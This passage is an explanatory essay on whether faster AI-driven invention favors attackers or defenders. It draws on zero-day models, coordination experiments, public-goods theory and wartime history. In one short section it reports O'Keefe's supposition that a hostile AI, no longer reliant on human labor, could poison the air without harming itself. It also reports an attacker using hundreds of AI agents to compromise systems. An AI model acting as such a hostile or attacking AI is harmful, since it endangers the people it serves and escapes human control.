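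Adding the same number of troops to both sides of a border can favor the defender. A defender who doesn't know where the attack will come spreads troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates them. Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate this with ten possible points of attack, a limit on how many troops can usefully fight at one point, and defenders who are twice as effective because they fight from prepared positions. If the limit is one division and each side has two, every point has a fifth of a division defending it. The attacker can send a full division to each of two points, lose two-fifths of a division at each, and get 1.2 divisions through. If each side has five divisions, every point has half a division defending it, which is enough to stop the one division the attacker can use there.

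They suggest that cost helps explain why France didn't extend the Maginot Line, its chain of fortifications, along the Belgian border before the Second World War. Germany exploited the gap. If both sides had had twice the resources, the defense might have done notably better.

For software, Garfinkel and Dafoe count the flaws that the attacker knows and the defender doesn't, called zero-days. Let N be the total number of flaws, A the number the attacker finds and D the number the defender finds. If the two search independently and neither has found everything, the expected number of zero-days is:

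E[S] = A × (N − D)/N

If there are 100 flaws and each side finds ten, the attacker can expect to have nine zero-days. That number peaks at 25 when each side finds 50, then falls to nine when each finds 90 and to zero when each finds all 100.

The late stage is less safe for defenders than it looks. If an intruder needs only one overlooked flaw, as *Superintelligence Strategy* argues, nine zero-days are as bad as 25. Even when each side finds 99 of the 100 flaws, the attacker can still expect to find about one that the defender missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe offer a partial answer by suggesting that automated tools may tend to find the same flaws. The more the searches overlap, the fewer zero-days remain. That could matter a good deal if attackers and defenders rent the same AI models.

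The pattern also depends on defenders being able to cover every line of attack, which missile defense probably can't do. If each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of stopping its missile, then on average two missiles get through when ten face ten interceptors, and 20 get through when 100 face 100. To cover every line of attack, a defender would need something like a solid wall of interceptors, which would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe think full coverage is more plausible for defensive drones, which can hover and coordinate, but far from certain.

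Their result is about the amount of effort, but faster invention can have the same effect as more effort by making each hour of searching more productive. Both sides would then get through the dangerous middle stage sooner. However, the software model assumes that no new flaws appear and that a flaw becomes harmless as soon as the defender discovers it, with no deployment lag.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) drops both assumptions. In its model, new flaws keep arriving, defenders must find them and then work through a queue of repairs, and attackers who exploit a flaw attract others. The average number of attacks per flaw stays finite only if the attackers' growth rate is below both the defenders' discovery rate and their spare repair capacity. In the starting example, attackers grow at a rate of 0.15, discovery runs at 0.25 and spare capacity is 0.20,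 and the average is 34 attacks per flaw. The paper then doubles the abilities of both sides. Spare capacity rises to 1.20 and discovery to 0.50, but attacker growth rises to 0.55. Because attacker growth now exceeds the discovery rate, the few flaws that stay undiscovered for a long time make the average infinite.

The jump occurs partly because attackers recruit twice as fast while each still takes as long as before to exploit a flaw and leave. If they also did that twice as fast, growth would be 0.30 and the average number of attacks per flaw would stay finite. If every rate in the model doubled, including the arrival of new flaws, there would again be 34 attacks per flaw, in half the time. In a variant where attackers lose interest, the average never becomes infinite. The example therefore shows that defenders can double their speed and still lose ground if their slowest step is too slow,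 but not that equal acceleration generally favors attackers.

### Attackers have to wait too

Attackers also have work to do after inventing a method. Lohn notes that an intruder may need to study a target before breaking in and again before preparing the next stage. This helps explain why governments place hidden access in other countries' infrastructure during peacetime. Attackers may also delay on purpose, because using a method gives defenders a chance to observe it and adapt. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a 2017 study in which turning a known flaw into a working exploit took about three weeks on average.

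AI is shortening these lags. In a 2026 campaign that Cosandal and colleagues cite, an attacker used hundreds of AI agents against recently disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program. The agents first broke into a system in under four hours, and the campaign compromised at least 440 systems in 48 countries. A company that installs a patch after two weeks has a week to spare if attackers need three weeks to build an exploit, but is exposed for almost two weeks if they need only four hours.

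Physical and biological attacks can take longer to prepare than computer attacks. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* notes that someone can launch a computer attack from a laptop, while a biological weapon requires access to a laboratory and a radiological one requires radioactive material. AI can shorten the planning, but it doesn't supply the laboratory or the material. The extra time protects people only if defenders use it, and an attacker who prepares in secret gives them no reason to hurry.

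### How much deployment has to speed up

A defense can arrive in time even if deployment speeds up less than invention. In the earlier illustration, invention became ten times faster and the defense took seven years longer to deploy than the attack, so a defense with a ten-year head start needed deployment to become seven times faster. With a 20-year head start, 3.5 times faster is enough, while a five-year head start requires 14 times. A defense that has no head start and takes longer to deploy than the attack will be late however fast deployment becomes.

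Defenders can also act in time by choosing defenses that need little deployment. A company that runs its software on its own servers can install a verified version for every customer at once. In Buterin's story set in 2042, an update enables millions of air testers to recognize a new virus. People still have to manufacture the testers and install filters in buildings beforehand, but they can start before anyone knows which virus is coming.

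## The case that there is no general answer

The argument that AI will favor attackers and the argument that it will favor defenders both assume that new technology can greatly shift the offense-defense balance. Some skeptics think the balance hardly moves, because people adapt to new weapons. Others think there are many balances, and that the same invention can help attackers in one field and defenders in another.

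### Six centuries without a trend

Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023) that the balance between attack and defense is usually stable. The main evidence is a chart of the share of the world's population killed in armed conflict each year since 1400. That share varies widely but has almost no long-run trend, even though soldiers fought with swords and horses in 1640 and with tanks and aircraft in 1940.

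The figures come from a catalogue by the political scientist Peter Brecke. According to Our World in Data's *Global death rate in violent political conflicts over the long run* (2023), it covers political conflicts that killed at least 32 people in a year and is meant to include deaths from hunger and disease. It is incomplete, especially for early centuries and places outside Europe. Business Insider's *This insane chart shows how violence has spiked* gives the peaks as about 150 deaths per 100,000 people in the Thirty Years' War, 90 in the First World War and 200 in the Second. In 2000 the rate was about 2, much as in 1400. NPR's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows* (2026) reports that around 244,600 people died in conflicts in 2025, the most since 1994. That is about 3 per 100,000, far below the peaks, though the death count comes from a different database.

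Tabarrok sees the same stability in computer security. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet no country has gained a decisive advantage, and viruses and ransomware threaten only a small part of the online economy. The American military's computer security budget grew by about 4 percent a year from 1980 to 2020, or nearly fivefold, which Tabarrok considers roughly in line with economic growth and the move of business onto the internet. Reading a human genome has become about a million times cheaper, with no noticeable change in biological attacks. Tabarrok thinks people who predict a huge upset therefore need good evidence that AI is different, but doesn't think these trends prove that AI will be harmless.

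Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that nearly every attacker is also a defender. Invaders have to hold the land they take, and hackers have to protect their own machines, so a technology that makes one of these tasks easier may not change who has power over whom. A follow-up essay, *A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance*, adds an economic argument. People who predicted that an oil shortage would make society collapse extrapolated the price of oil but ignored the substitutes that a high price would encourage. Similarly, if $10,000 worth of drones can sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, a navy will buy any protection that costs less than the ships it saves.

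### What the flat line hides

The chart has a logarithmic axis, so each step up multiplies the death rate by ten. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objected that the rate moves over several orders of magnitude, and that even if it always returns to equilibrium, he would be unhappy to see pandemic deaths rise ten-thousandfold first. The war figures above span a smaller but still enormous range, about a hundredfold. At today's world population, 2 deaths per 100,000 means 160,000 deaths a year, and 200 means 16 million. The worst years may have been worse than the chart shows, because Our World in Data spreads each war's deaths evenly over its duration.

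The lack of a trend is also weak evidence, because a few huge wars account for so many of the deaths. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) describes the largest wars between states since 1823 with a power law. The estimated exponent is 1.53, so the chance that a large war kills more than x people is proportional to x^−0.53. Large wars that pass a given death toll are therefore only about 3.4 times as common as those that pass ten times that toll, and a single war can kill more people than all the others in its century combined. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) estimates that it would take nearly 100 more years to know whether the relative peace since 1945 is more than luck.

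The same shortage of data weakens one reply to Tabarrok. Cullen O'Keefe, in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, notes that the deadliest conflicts appear to have become deadlier since 1600. A commenter suggests that this is only because wars came to involve more of the world at once. The English Civil War, for example, killed perhaps 4.5 percent of the country's people but hardly affected the global death rate.

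O'Keefe's more basic objection is that deaths don't measure the offense-defense balance. A strong defense can prolong a war and so increase deaths, as it may have in the First World War. A brief advantage can also be decisive, and a conquered people gains little when its conquerors later have to defend themselves. O'Keefe adds that a hostile AI might not need to protect itself from its own weapon. If it no longer depended on human labor, for example, it could poison the air without much danger to itself. Tabarrok's explanation for stability wouldn't apply to such an attacker.

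The record of computer attacks is also misleading because people avoid putting valuable things where they can't protect them. Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* gives the example of voting over the internet, which would be convenient but hard to secure. If attackers became stronger, organizations might withdraw other services before anyone attacked them. Society would lose those services, but the loss wouldn't appear in a count of attacks.

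The economic argument for stability has a weakness, because an affordable defense is useful only if it arrives in time. A reply to *A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance* argues that opponents stay in balance when conditions change more slowly than they can adapt. A large, rapid change can let one side win outright, leaving the loser no chance to adapt. The chart can't rule this out for AI, because research as a whole never ran at ten times its usual speed during the centuries the chart covers.

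### Several balances at once

*You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance, Pt 1* rejects the idea of a single balance, stable or not, and illustrates the problem with invented countries. Suppose a flat country must spend $3 on an attack for every $1 that its mountainous neighbor spends on stopping it. That ratio, 3:1, favors defense. But the neighbor has built its army for attack, and the plains are exposed, so when the neighbor attacks the ratio is 1:6, which favors offense. Multiplying the two gives what the essay calls the compound balance:

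3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2

A result below 1 means both countries have reason to prefer attack. The flat country is bad at attacking but even worse at defending. Its neighbor is good at both, with a bigger advantage in attack. If the flat country builds fortifications that change the second ratio from 1:6 to 1:1, the compound balance rises to 3, and both countries have reason to prefer defense.

The fortifications could still make the flat country less safe. In the essay's example, a third country has a contagious weapon that it has never used because the disease might spread back across the border. If the fortifications seal the border, the third country no longer has that fear. The example is contrived, since few walls would stop a disease, but protection against one enemy can clearly change what another is willing to do.

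*Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) looks at how AI systems affect society as a whole instead of pairs of opponents. It lists six factors that shape this effect: what a system can do, who can use it, how easily people can modify it, how it spreads, what safeguards limit it, and the political and legal setting. The same system can favor offense in one use and defense in another.

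In Corsi and colleagues' main example, disinformation, most of the factors can help either side. A model with deep medical knowledge can write false health advice that looks authentic even to professionals, but it can also find subtle errors in such advice. If anyone can modify the model, propagandists can remove its filters, and defenders can quickly adapt it to detect new tricks. Corsi and colleagues think offense often has an early advantage because exploiting a weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. They don't say how much each factor matters, though, so their list is better for deciding what to examine than for predicting which side will win.

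The balance also depends on who is attacking whom. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), drawing on Rebecca Slayton's work, explains that the balance in computer security depends on the cost of building and managing capable organizations, which is higher for some than for others. Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, worries that if the best AI models keep getting more expensive to run, defenders may be unable to afford them for all their systems, while an attacker can concentrate on one part. This would help attackers even if research didn't speed up. But Withers expects the advantage to vary between tools and thinks decisions about research and deployment can change it.

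### Nine arguments on each side

Even within computer security, Lohn finds no single answer. Lohn's review of the literature collects nine arguments that defenders have the advantage and nine that attackers do, and considers how AI might affect each. Lohn doesn't pair them, but several address the same part of a conflict from opposite sides:

| For defenders | For attackers | Effect of faster AI |
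|---|---|---|
| Attackers must get through all the defenses | Attackers need only one success | Large: attackers can try more often, and defenders may detect them sooner |
| Attacks take time | Defenders have more bureaucracy | Large: attacks come with less warning, while approvals may stay slow |
| Defenders can observe their networks | Targets are easy to find | Small: making sense of more data matters more than speed |

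The first pair shows how the number of attempts matters. Suppose a network has five layers of defense, and an intruder has a 40 percent chance of getting through each, independently of the others. A single attempt succeeds about 1 percent of the time, so an intruder who makes ten attempts a year has about a 10 percent chance of breaking in at least once. If AI lets the intruder make 100 attempts a year, the chance rises to 64 percent. Three more layers of the same quality would bring it down to about 6 percent. The defender can therefore keep up by adding far fewer layers than the attacker adds attempts, as long as each new layer is independent. Lohn notes that more attempts also give defenders more chances to discover the attackers and disrupt their operations.

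In the second pair, faster technology helps attackers more wherever approval is the defender's slowest step. Organizations can shorten that step, for instance by automatically approving new versions of products they already use. Lohn also suggests that speed might favor defenders because attackers are already fast and so have less room to improve. Defenders could gain a lot by installing patches sooner.

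Speed matters much less in the third pair. Attackers can already scan the internet for vulnerable machines, so AI may not help them much. But defenders discard a lot of potentially useful data because it would overwhelm their staff. An AI that could interpret the data would help them even if it worked no faster than a person, provided intruders couldn't fool it.

Lohn considers the effect of speed for only seven of the 18 arguments. The others depend on factors such as scale, expertise and trust. Expert-level AI could help small organizations most, since it might let them protect themselves as well as large companies do, and they have fewer systems to defend.

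The answer may also change as AI improves. Lohn expects reliable AI to help defenders clean up large amounts of old code. More capable AI might then make undiscovered flaws plentiful, which would probably help attackers. Still better AI could return the advantage to defenders by writing provably secure software. The 2025 review treats AI as often too unreliable to work alone, but the PaperCut campaign, which involved hundreds of AI agents, suggests that attackers have already moved past that stage.

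Lohn lists nine arguments on each side but doesn't weigh them, so the equal count doesn't show that attack and defense are balanced. Experiments can test some of the arguments, but the result depends on what counts as winning. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) pitted AI attackers against AI defenders in contests that scored teams on keeping their systems running. When the researchers counted a defense as successful only if the system stayed available, they found no statistically significant difference between the two sides. This is evidence that attackers don't inevitably have the advantage in such contests, though it doesn't show that the sides are equal. It is also weak evidence about defenses that millions of people have to install.

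Attackers can choose the field that suits them, so it isn't reassuring in itself that the balance varies from field to field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that offense currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage. Strong computer security wouldn't make up for this. Otto and SammyDMartin take the point to the extreme and argue that losing one decisive domain means losing everything.

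### Where the three positions part

People who expect faster invention to favor attackers, people who expect it to favor defenders and people who reject any general answer disagree on five main questions:

- How does protection add up across people? If one careless person or unpatched machine can undo everyone else's efforts, attackers benefit from a world with more targets. If each additional air filter or vaccination makes everyone a little safer, partial coverage is already worth having.
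- What does history show? Tabarrok sees centuries of adaptation, while critics see temporary advantages that were long enough to destroy whole societies. They also disagree about whether past weapons are a good guide to inventions that arrive much faster.
- How fast can people deploy each kind of defense? The case for attackers is strongest for protections that need trials, construction or public approval, and the case for defenders is strongest for those that a supplier can install for all its customers at once.
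- Who gets new capabilities first? Defenders with early access may be able to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tools. That head start is worth little if the tools spread quickly or the repairs take too long.
- Can the public agree to a defense in time? Some protections require people to accept costs, inconvenience or surveillance before an attack has shown why they are needed. AI might help people understand the danger sooner, but they would still have to decide whether the protection is worth what they give up.

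## Whether protection depends on the weakest, the best or the total effort

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined Anarchia, a low-lying island where each inhabitant builds a dike along their own stretch of shore. If the sea comes over any one stretch, it floods the whole island, so everyone is only as safe as the lowest dike. The dikes are a public good because people benefit from them whether or not they helped build them. Hirshleifer recognized that contributions to a public good can combine in different ways, and that people's willingness to contribute depends on how they combine.

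Let x1, x2, …, xn be the contributions of n people and X the protection they all receive. Hirshleifer distinguished three rules:

| Rule | Formula | Example | Result of contributing 2, 5 and 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | X = min(x1, …, xn) | Dikes around an island | 2 |
| Best shot | X = max(x1, …, xn) | Several batteries firing at one incoming missile, where a single hit saves the city | 9 |
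| Summation | X = x1 + … + xn | A wall whose strength depends on all the builders' work | 16 |

If the person contributing 2 contributes 3 instead, protection rises by one under weakest link and summation but does not change under best shot.

Many real defenses fall between these rules. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to the original article, gives a formula for cases between weakest link and summation. It ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight:

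X = w1x1 + w2x2 + … + wnxn

Weights of 1, 0 and 0 give the weakest-link rule, and weights of 1, 1 and 1 give the sum. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the contributions in the table produce 6.75. These last weights might describe an office network in which the worst-protected computer matters most, but good protection on the others still limits the damage.

A defense can also depend on the best effort at one level and the weakest at the next. Any of several interceptors can stop a missile, but the defender has to stop every missile. If each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of a hit, three have a 99.2 percent chance of stopping a single missile. With three interceptors for each of 100 missiles, the chance of stopping them all is only 45 percent.

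### Who contributes too little

Under summation, people stop contributing when a little more would cost them more than they personally gain, even if it would help everyone else. Best shot usually makes this worse because one actor has to bear the whole cost. Suppose a missile battery costs $3 million and would be worth $2 million to each of 100 towns. Together the towns would gain $200 million, but none will buy it alone. The weakest-link rule leaves the least room for free riding, since anyone who builds a lower dike also puts their own house at risk of flooding.

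*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested these predictions in experiments where participants contributed in turn. The results strongly confirmed that free riding is least common under weakest link and most common under best shot.

Taking turns makes the weakest-link case easier, however. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) shows that the first of two people to act can safely build as high as the less motivated one would want, because the other will match it. Defenders who have to act at the same time don't have that assurance.

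Weakest-link protection can be poor even without free riding. In Varian's model, each participant weighs the benefit they get from a working system against the cost of their own effort. When reliability depends on the total effort or the best effort, the participant with the highest ratio of benefit to cost determines it, and the others free-ride. When reliability depends on the weakest effort, the participant with the lowest ratio determines it, because nobody gains by doing more than that participant does.

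For example, suppose the probability that the system works is 1 − e^(−X), and three firms have benefit-cost ratios of 20, 2 and 1.25. Acting alone, they would choose reliabilities of 95, 50 and 20 percent. The system they share is then 95 percent reliable under summation or best shot, but 20 percent reliable under weakest link. Adding a firm can't lower the highest ratio or raise the lowest one, so Varian finds that larger systems tend to be more reliable under summation and less reliable under weakest link.

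Suppose there are 100 identical firms, each with a ratio of 2. Under summation they produce 50 percent reliability, although 99.5 percent would be best for the group. Under weakest link they also produce 50 percent, but this is the best level for the group because any improvement requires all 100 firms to spend more. Subsidies or cheaper protection would help the firms in the weakest-link case, but appeals to stop shirking would not.

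These ratios count only a firm's own losses. As Anderson, Moore and colleagues (2007) write in *Incentives and Information Security*, the people who guard a system often don't suffer the full costs of its failure, so they protect it less than would be best for society. The owner of a hijacked router may not notice that criminals are using it to attack a hospital.

Legal liability can correct this, but the right form depends on whose effort determines protection. When protection depends on total effort, Varian would make the party that can prevent failure most cheaply pay for the others' losses. When it depends on the weakest effort, everyone must take care, and full compensation would remove the other parties' reason to do so. A court should instead set a standard of care and hold liable only those who fall short of it. On this analysis, Buterin's proposal to make owners liable when an AI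 hacks their equipment would work better with such a standard.

Varian also sketches a contest between one attacker and one defender. If the defender has the lower ratio of cost to benefit, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep it that way. If the attacker has the lower ratio, the defender has to make the maximum effort and the attacker keeps attacking. Suppose the ratios are 0.1 for the defender and 0.2 for the attacker. If AI cuts the cost of effort to a tenth for both, the defender still has the lower ratio. If it cuts the cost to a third for the attacker alone, the attacker's ratio falls to 0.07 and the outcome reverses. The sketch has only one defender, but on a shared network the attacker can look for the defender with the highest ratio, who may also be the one that AI has helped least.

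### Why groups settle for too little

Another problem is that no islander wants to build a dike higher than the lowest neighbor's. If everyone expects low dikes, everyone builds them, even though all would prefer high ones. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports laboratory experiments on this problem.

Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, describes the design. Groups of 14 to 16 students each chose a whole number from 1 to 7 without communicating. A player's pay in dollars was:

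0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − 0.10 × (own number)

Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned $0.10. The experimenters announced the lowest number after every round.

Choices varied widely at first and then fell quickly. Within ten rounds, 72 percent of the players had reached the lowest number. *Credible Assignments and Performance Bonuses in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game* (Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit, 2011) reports that none of the seven groups ever had a minimum above 4, and no group kept its minimum above 1 for more than three rounds.

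The players' choices were reasonable. A player who is choosing between 1 and 7, and expects everyone else to pick one of those two numbers, earns more on average from 7 only if there is at least an even chance that all the others pick it. With one partner, that partner has to be at least 50 percent likely to choose 7. With 15 others deciding independently, each has to be more than 95 percent likely to choose it. This fits Crawford's observation that most people seem to consider the highest number a good bet in small groups but not in large ones.

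When a higher number cost the same students nothing, 84 percent chose 7 at once, and by the fifth round 96 percent did. When the cost returned, 84 percent fell to the lowest number within five rounds. So making a defense free to install may achieve more than explaining why it matters. But even 96 percent may not be enough for a true weakest-link good. If each of 15 people independently has a 96 percent chance of doing the right thing, the chance that all of them do is 54 percent.

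Researchers have tried several remedies, which Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit review. Blume and Ortmann let players announce their intentions before each round, and only one of eight groups then chose 7 throughout. Brandts and Cooper found that bonuses for coordinating helped, but larger bonuses worked no better than smaller ones, and letting managers talk to their workers helped more than bonuses did. Weber began with groups of about two, which coordinate easily, and added members slowly enough that the larger group kept coordinating.

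In their own experiment, Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit gave players written instructions to choose the number that would pay everyone the most. The instructions worked in groups that stayed together, but only if somebody also read them aloud, so that all the players knew the others had heard them. When the groups changed at random between rounds, the instructions failed and only a bonus worked. Companies and agencies that have dealt with each other for years may likewise be able to follow a shared plan, but under compression, a quick succession of new dangers may require cooperation between organizations that have never worked together.

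Real defenders face obstacles that these students didn't, since the students all had the same costs and knew it. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg analyze weakest-link goods whose contributors know only their own costs, and find that even the best equilibrium is inefficient. In most real defenses, though, a lone contributor fares better than in the students' game. A company that secures its own computers usually gets some protection even if its neighbors do nothing.

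### The first attacker and the last defender

The rules also determine how long a defense takes to become effective. Suppose N sites each install a defense after a random delay that averages T days. The delays are independent and exponential, meaning that a site that hasn't installed the defense yet is equally likely to do so on any given day, however long it has already waited. The average wait for the first installation is T/N, the wait for the next is T/(N − 1), and so on until the last remaining site takes another T days. These waits add up to approximately:

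T(ln N + 0.58)

For 1,000 sites with an average delay of 40 days, half are protected after 28 days, but the last one takes about 300. About 117 of those 300 days are spent waiting for the last ten sites.

Attackers who work separately, by contrast, may need only one of them to succeed. If M attackers each need A days on average, again with exponential delays, the first succeeds after about A/M days. With 100 attackers who need an average of 100 days each, the first succeeds after about one day, when about 975 of the 1,000 sites are still unprotected.

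Adding participants therefore affects the two sides differently. Raising the number of sites from a thousand to a million less than doubles the time until the last one is protected, from 300 days to about 575. Raising the number of attackers from 100 to 10,000 makes the first success come a hundred times sooner, but the difference is less than a day. Once the first attack comes almost immediately, the length of the exposure window depends mostly on the slowest defenders.

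If AI made both sides ten times faster, the window would shrink to about 30 days, and the attackers would still be first. If only the attackers became faster, the window would grow by less than a day.

The estimate for attackers depends heavily on the assumption that one of them can succeed by luck on the first day. This is plausible when attackers try known methods on many computers, but implausible when they must grow a pathogen. If every attacker needs at least 60 days of preparation, followed by a random delay that averages 40, the average is still 100 days. But the first of 100 attackers now succeeds after 60.4 days instead of one, and by then only about 220 sites remain unprotected. For defenders the assumption may be too optimistic, since some owners never install a patch, in which case a true weakest-link defense is never complete.

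### Defenses that tolerate gaps

Many defenses work well before the last person has them. A contagious disease spreads only if each case infects more than one other person on average. Let R0 be the number that a case would infect if nobody were immune. If a fraction p of the population is immune and people mix at random, each case infects R0(1 − p) others. That number falls below one, and the outbreak shrinks, when p exceeds:

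1 − 1/R0

The threshold is 67 percent for an R0 of 3 and 93 percent for an R0 of 15, the figure in Buterin's example. If a vaccine fully protects only 80 percent of the people who get it, coverage has to reach 83 percent for an R0 of 3. For an R0 of 15, vaccinating everyone would not be enough alone to reach the threshold. People also don't mix at random, so an outbreak can continue in a community where few people are immune, even if the population as a whole is above the threshold.

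With the same exponential delays as before and a fully effective vaccine, a population reaches the threshold after T × ln R0 days, however large it is. For an average delay of 40 days and 1,000 people or sites, the waits are:

| The defense works once | Average wait |
|---|---|
| One site has it | 1 hour |
| Half the sites have it | 28 days |
| Enough people are immune, R0 = 3 | 44 days |
| Enough people are immune, R0 = 15 | 108 days |
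| Every site has it | 300 days |

The deployment lag of a defense can thus differ by a factor of thousands even when people install it at the same rate. These waits are idealized and assume smooth adoption, whereas a real vaccination campaign also has to manufacture the doses and persuade people to take them.

The same vaccine can be a weakest-link good among countries. Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) treats disease eradication this way. The last natural smallpox infection occurred in Somalia in 1977. If the disease had survived there, it could have returned to any country that stopped vaccinating. This gave rich countries a selfish reason to help pay for vaccination in poor ones. On the island, the equivalent would be for the richest resident to raise the poorest neighbor's dike, which works only if the neighbor allows it and somebody can do the work there.

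Inventing a defense is often closer to a best-shot problem. One laboratory can design a vaccine for the world, and one engineer can write the patch that millions of computers need. Installing the patch is also a best-shot problem when the software runs on the supplier's own servers. AI research therefore tends to speed up the part of a defense that needs only one success.

Layers of defense can protect a single site when one layer fails, but an intruder can still succeed by trying many sites. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, an intruder who tries 1,000 such sites has a 63 percent chance of getting into at least one. The consequences then depend on whether the damage spreads beyond where it began.

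Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, points out that isolation could contain the damage even on Hirshleifer's island, because a resident can build a dike around all of their own land, including the border with the neighbor. Suppose two residents split a square island in half. A shared dike around the island is four sides long. If one resident encloses their own half, that takes three sides, and the other can use the inner wall and build only two more, for a total of five. This takes 25 percent more wall, but the first resident no longer depends on the second. Brooks shows that separate dikes can be better overall than a shared one if the second resident places little value on protection.

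Hospitals and power companies can do something similar by separating their most important equipment from the rest of their networks, though this is less convenient. Isolation is less useful when the separate parts share a weakness. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, model financial institutions whose AI agents all rely on one underlying model. Separating the agents limits how far problems spread between them, but a flaw in the shared model can affect them all at once, and adding more agents doesn't reduce that risk. Suppliers that can protect every customer with one fix create the same kind of dependence, because one bad update can also harm every customer.

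### Defenses that attackers wear down

The calculations so far assume that a defense keeps working once it is in place. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models computer security without that assumption. In this model, attackers' AI makes attacks stronger and also makes the defender's AI less effective, for example by learning to avoid detection or by overwhelming analysts with false alarms. Bono calls this loss of effectiveness the adversarial discount.

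The probability q that an attack succeeds is:

q = q0h / [q0h + (1 − q0)(1 + δds)]

Here q0 is the probability before either side uses AI, h is how much AI strengthens the attack, and d is the defender's investment in AI. The effectiveness of that investment is δ, which falls as the attacker invests more. The last term, s, is the breadth of warning signals the defender can process.

Suppose q0 is 20 percent and the defender's AI lowers it to 4.8 percent (δds = 4). If the attacker's AI doubles the strength of the attack, the probability rises to 9.1 percent. If it also halves the effectiveness of the defender's AI, the probability reaches 14.3 percent, and the defender loses most of the improvement even though it has removed no protections.

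Investing in defense can also encourage attackers to invest, because it gives them more to undermine. If the defense erodes slowly, enough spending on defense makes AI attacks unprofitable and attackers stop using AI, but if it erodes quickly, both sides keep spending heavily. Under certain conditions the contest settles at the same point regardless of who starts first, though a defender who starts late suffers more breaches before then.

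Bono then considers a defender with N "surfaces," the places where an intruder can attack, such as email, laptops and online accounts. The measure of advantage is R0, which here has nothing to do with disease. It compares how much the first unit of AI investment helps the attacker with how much it helps the defender, so a value below 1 favors the defender. If the defender has to divide a fixed capacity for processing signals among all the surfaces, the formula is:

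R0 = αN / [δ0s(1 + γ(N − 1))]

In this formula α is the strength that the first unit of AI adds to an attack, and δ0 is the effectiveness of the defender's AI before attackers adapt. The most important term is γ, which measures how much a warning on one surface helps detect attacks on the others, from 0 for no sharing to 1 for full sharing.

A defender with R0 = 0.5 on a single surface has the advantage. With ten surfaces and no sharing, R0 rises to 5, which gives the attacker a large advantage. Sharing at γ = 0.5 lowers R0 to 0.91, and full sharing returns it to 0.5 for any number of surfaces. In Hirshleifer's terms, full sharing makes warning signals a summation good, because each surface benefits from the total.

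Full sharing doesn't remove the weakest-link problem, because R0 measures the value of additional investment, not the overall risk. In the example above, before attackers adopt AI, a single surface has a 4.8 percent chance of a breach. With ten surfaces and no sharing, the chance of a breach on at least one is 81 percent. Full sharing lowers it to 39 percent, which is still eight times the risk of a single surface.

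Sharing can also change how attackers behave. A complex attack on several surfaces leaves related traces, and a defender who connects them can recognize the attack. Bono argues that enough sharing pushes attackers toward simpler and less powerful methods, though a determined government attacking an important target probably won't give up.

Bono expects organizations to spend too much on private defense and too little on shared warnings. A bank that improves its own security may mostly divert attackers to another bank, whereas a warning it shares helps all of them. Bono argues for this conclusion but doesn't derive it from a model with many defenders. When intruders compromise a supplier whose software then carries the attack to its customers, shared warnings can help detect what the intruders do next, but they can't stop the compromise from spreading.

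But some defenses remain effective as attackers become more capable. Nagaraj and Lee distinguish detection, which defenders have to keep improving, from removing a dangerous function altogether. If an AI agent has no means of making an irreversible payment, a cleverer attacker can't trick it into making one. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, this difference is larger when AI advances faster, because detection loses its value sooner while removal remains effective.

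## What happened when weapons and countermeasures arrived close together

During the First World War, attackers wore down or bypassed the protection against poison gas several times in just over two years. On April 22, 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops released chlorine against French and Canadian units that had no masks, and captured much of the ground the Allies held there. Within eleven days, the British army was handing out cotton wool wrapped in muslin as protection.

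Better masks followed quickly. Later in May, soldiers received the Black Veil respirator, a cotton pad soaked in chemicals that neutralize chlorine. In July they received the P helmet, a treated cloth hood with eyepieces and a valve for breathing out, and manufacturers made about 9 million of them. These masks took little research because chemists already knew how chlorine reacts. Factories already made the cloth, and officers could order every soldier to wear a mask.

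On December 19, 1915, the German army first used phosgene, a gas deadlier than chlorine, against British troops. The P helmet gave some protection against it, and the British held their line. In late 1916, about a year and a half after Ypres, the British introduced the small box respirator, a rubberized face mask with a hose leading to a canister of absorbent chemicals, which worked well against both gases. Then, in July 1917, German gunners began firing mustard gas, which burns the skin. The respirator still protected the eyes and lungs, but no army could keep millions of soldiers covered from head to foot, and the war ended 16 months later without a satisfactory defense against mustard gas.

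### Bombers and radar

In November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a leading member of the British government, told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through." At the time, bombers could outrun many fighters, and defenders had little warning of a raid. Designers soon built faster fighters using the same improvements in engines and airframes that had made bombers fast. In February 1935 Arnold Wilkins and Robert Watson-Watt detected an aircraft eight miles away by the radio waves it reflected.

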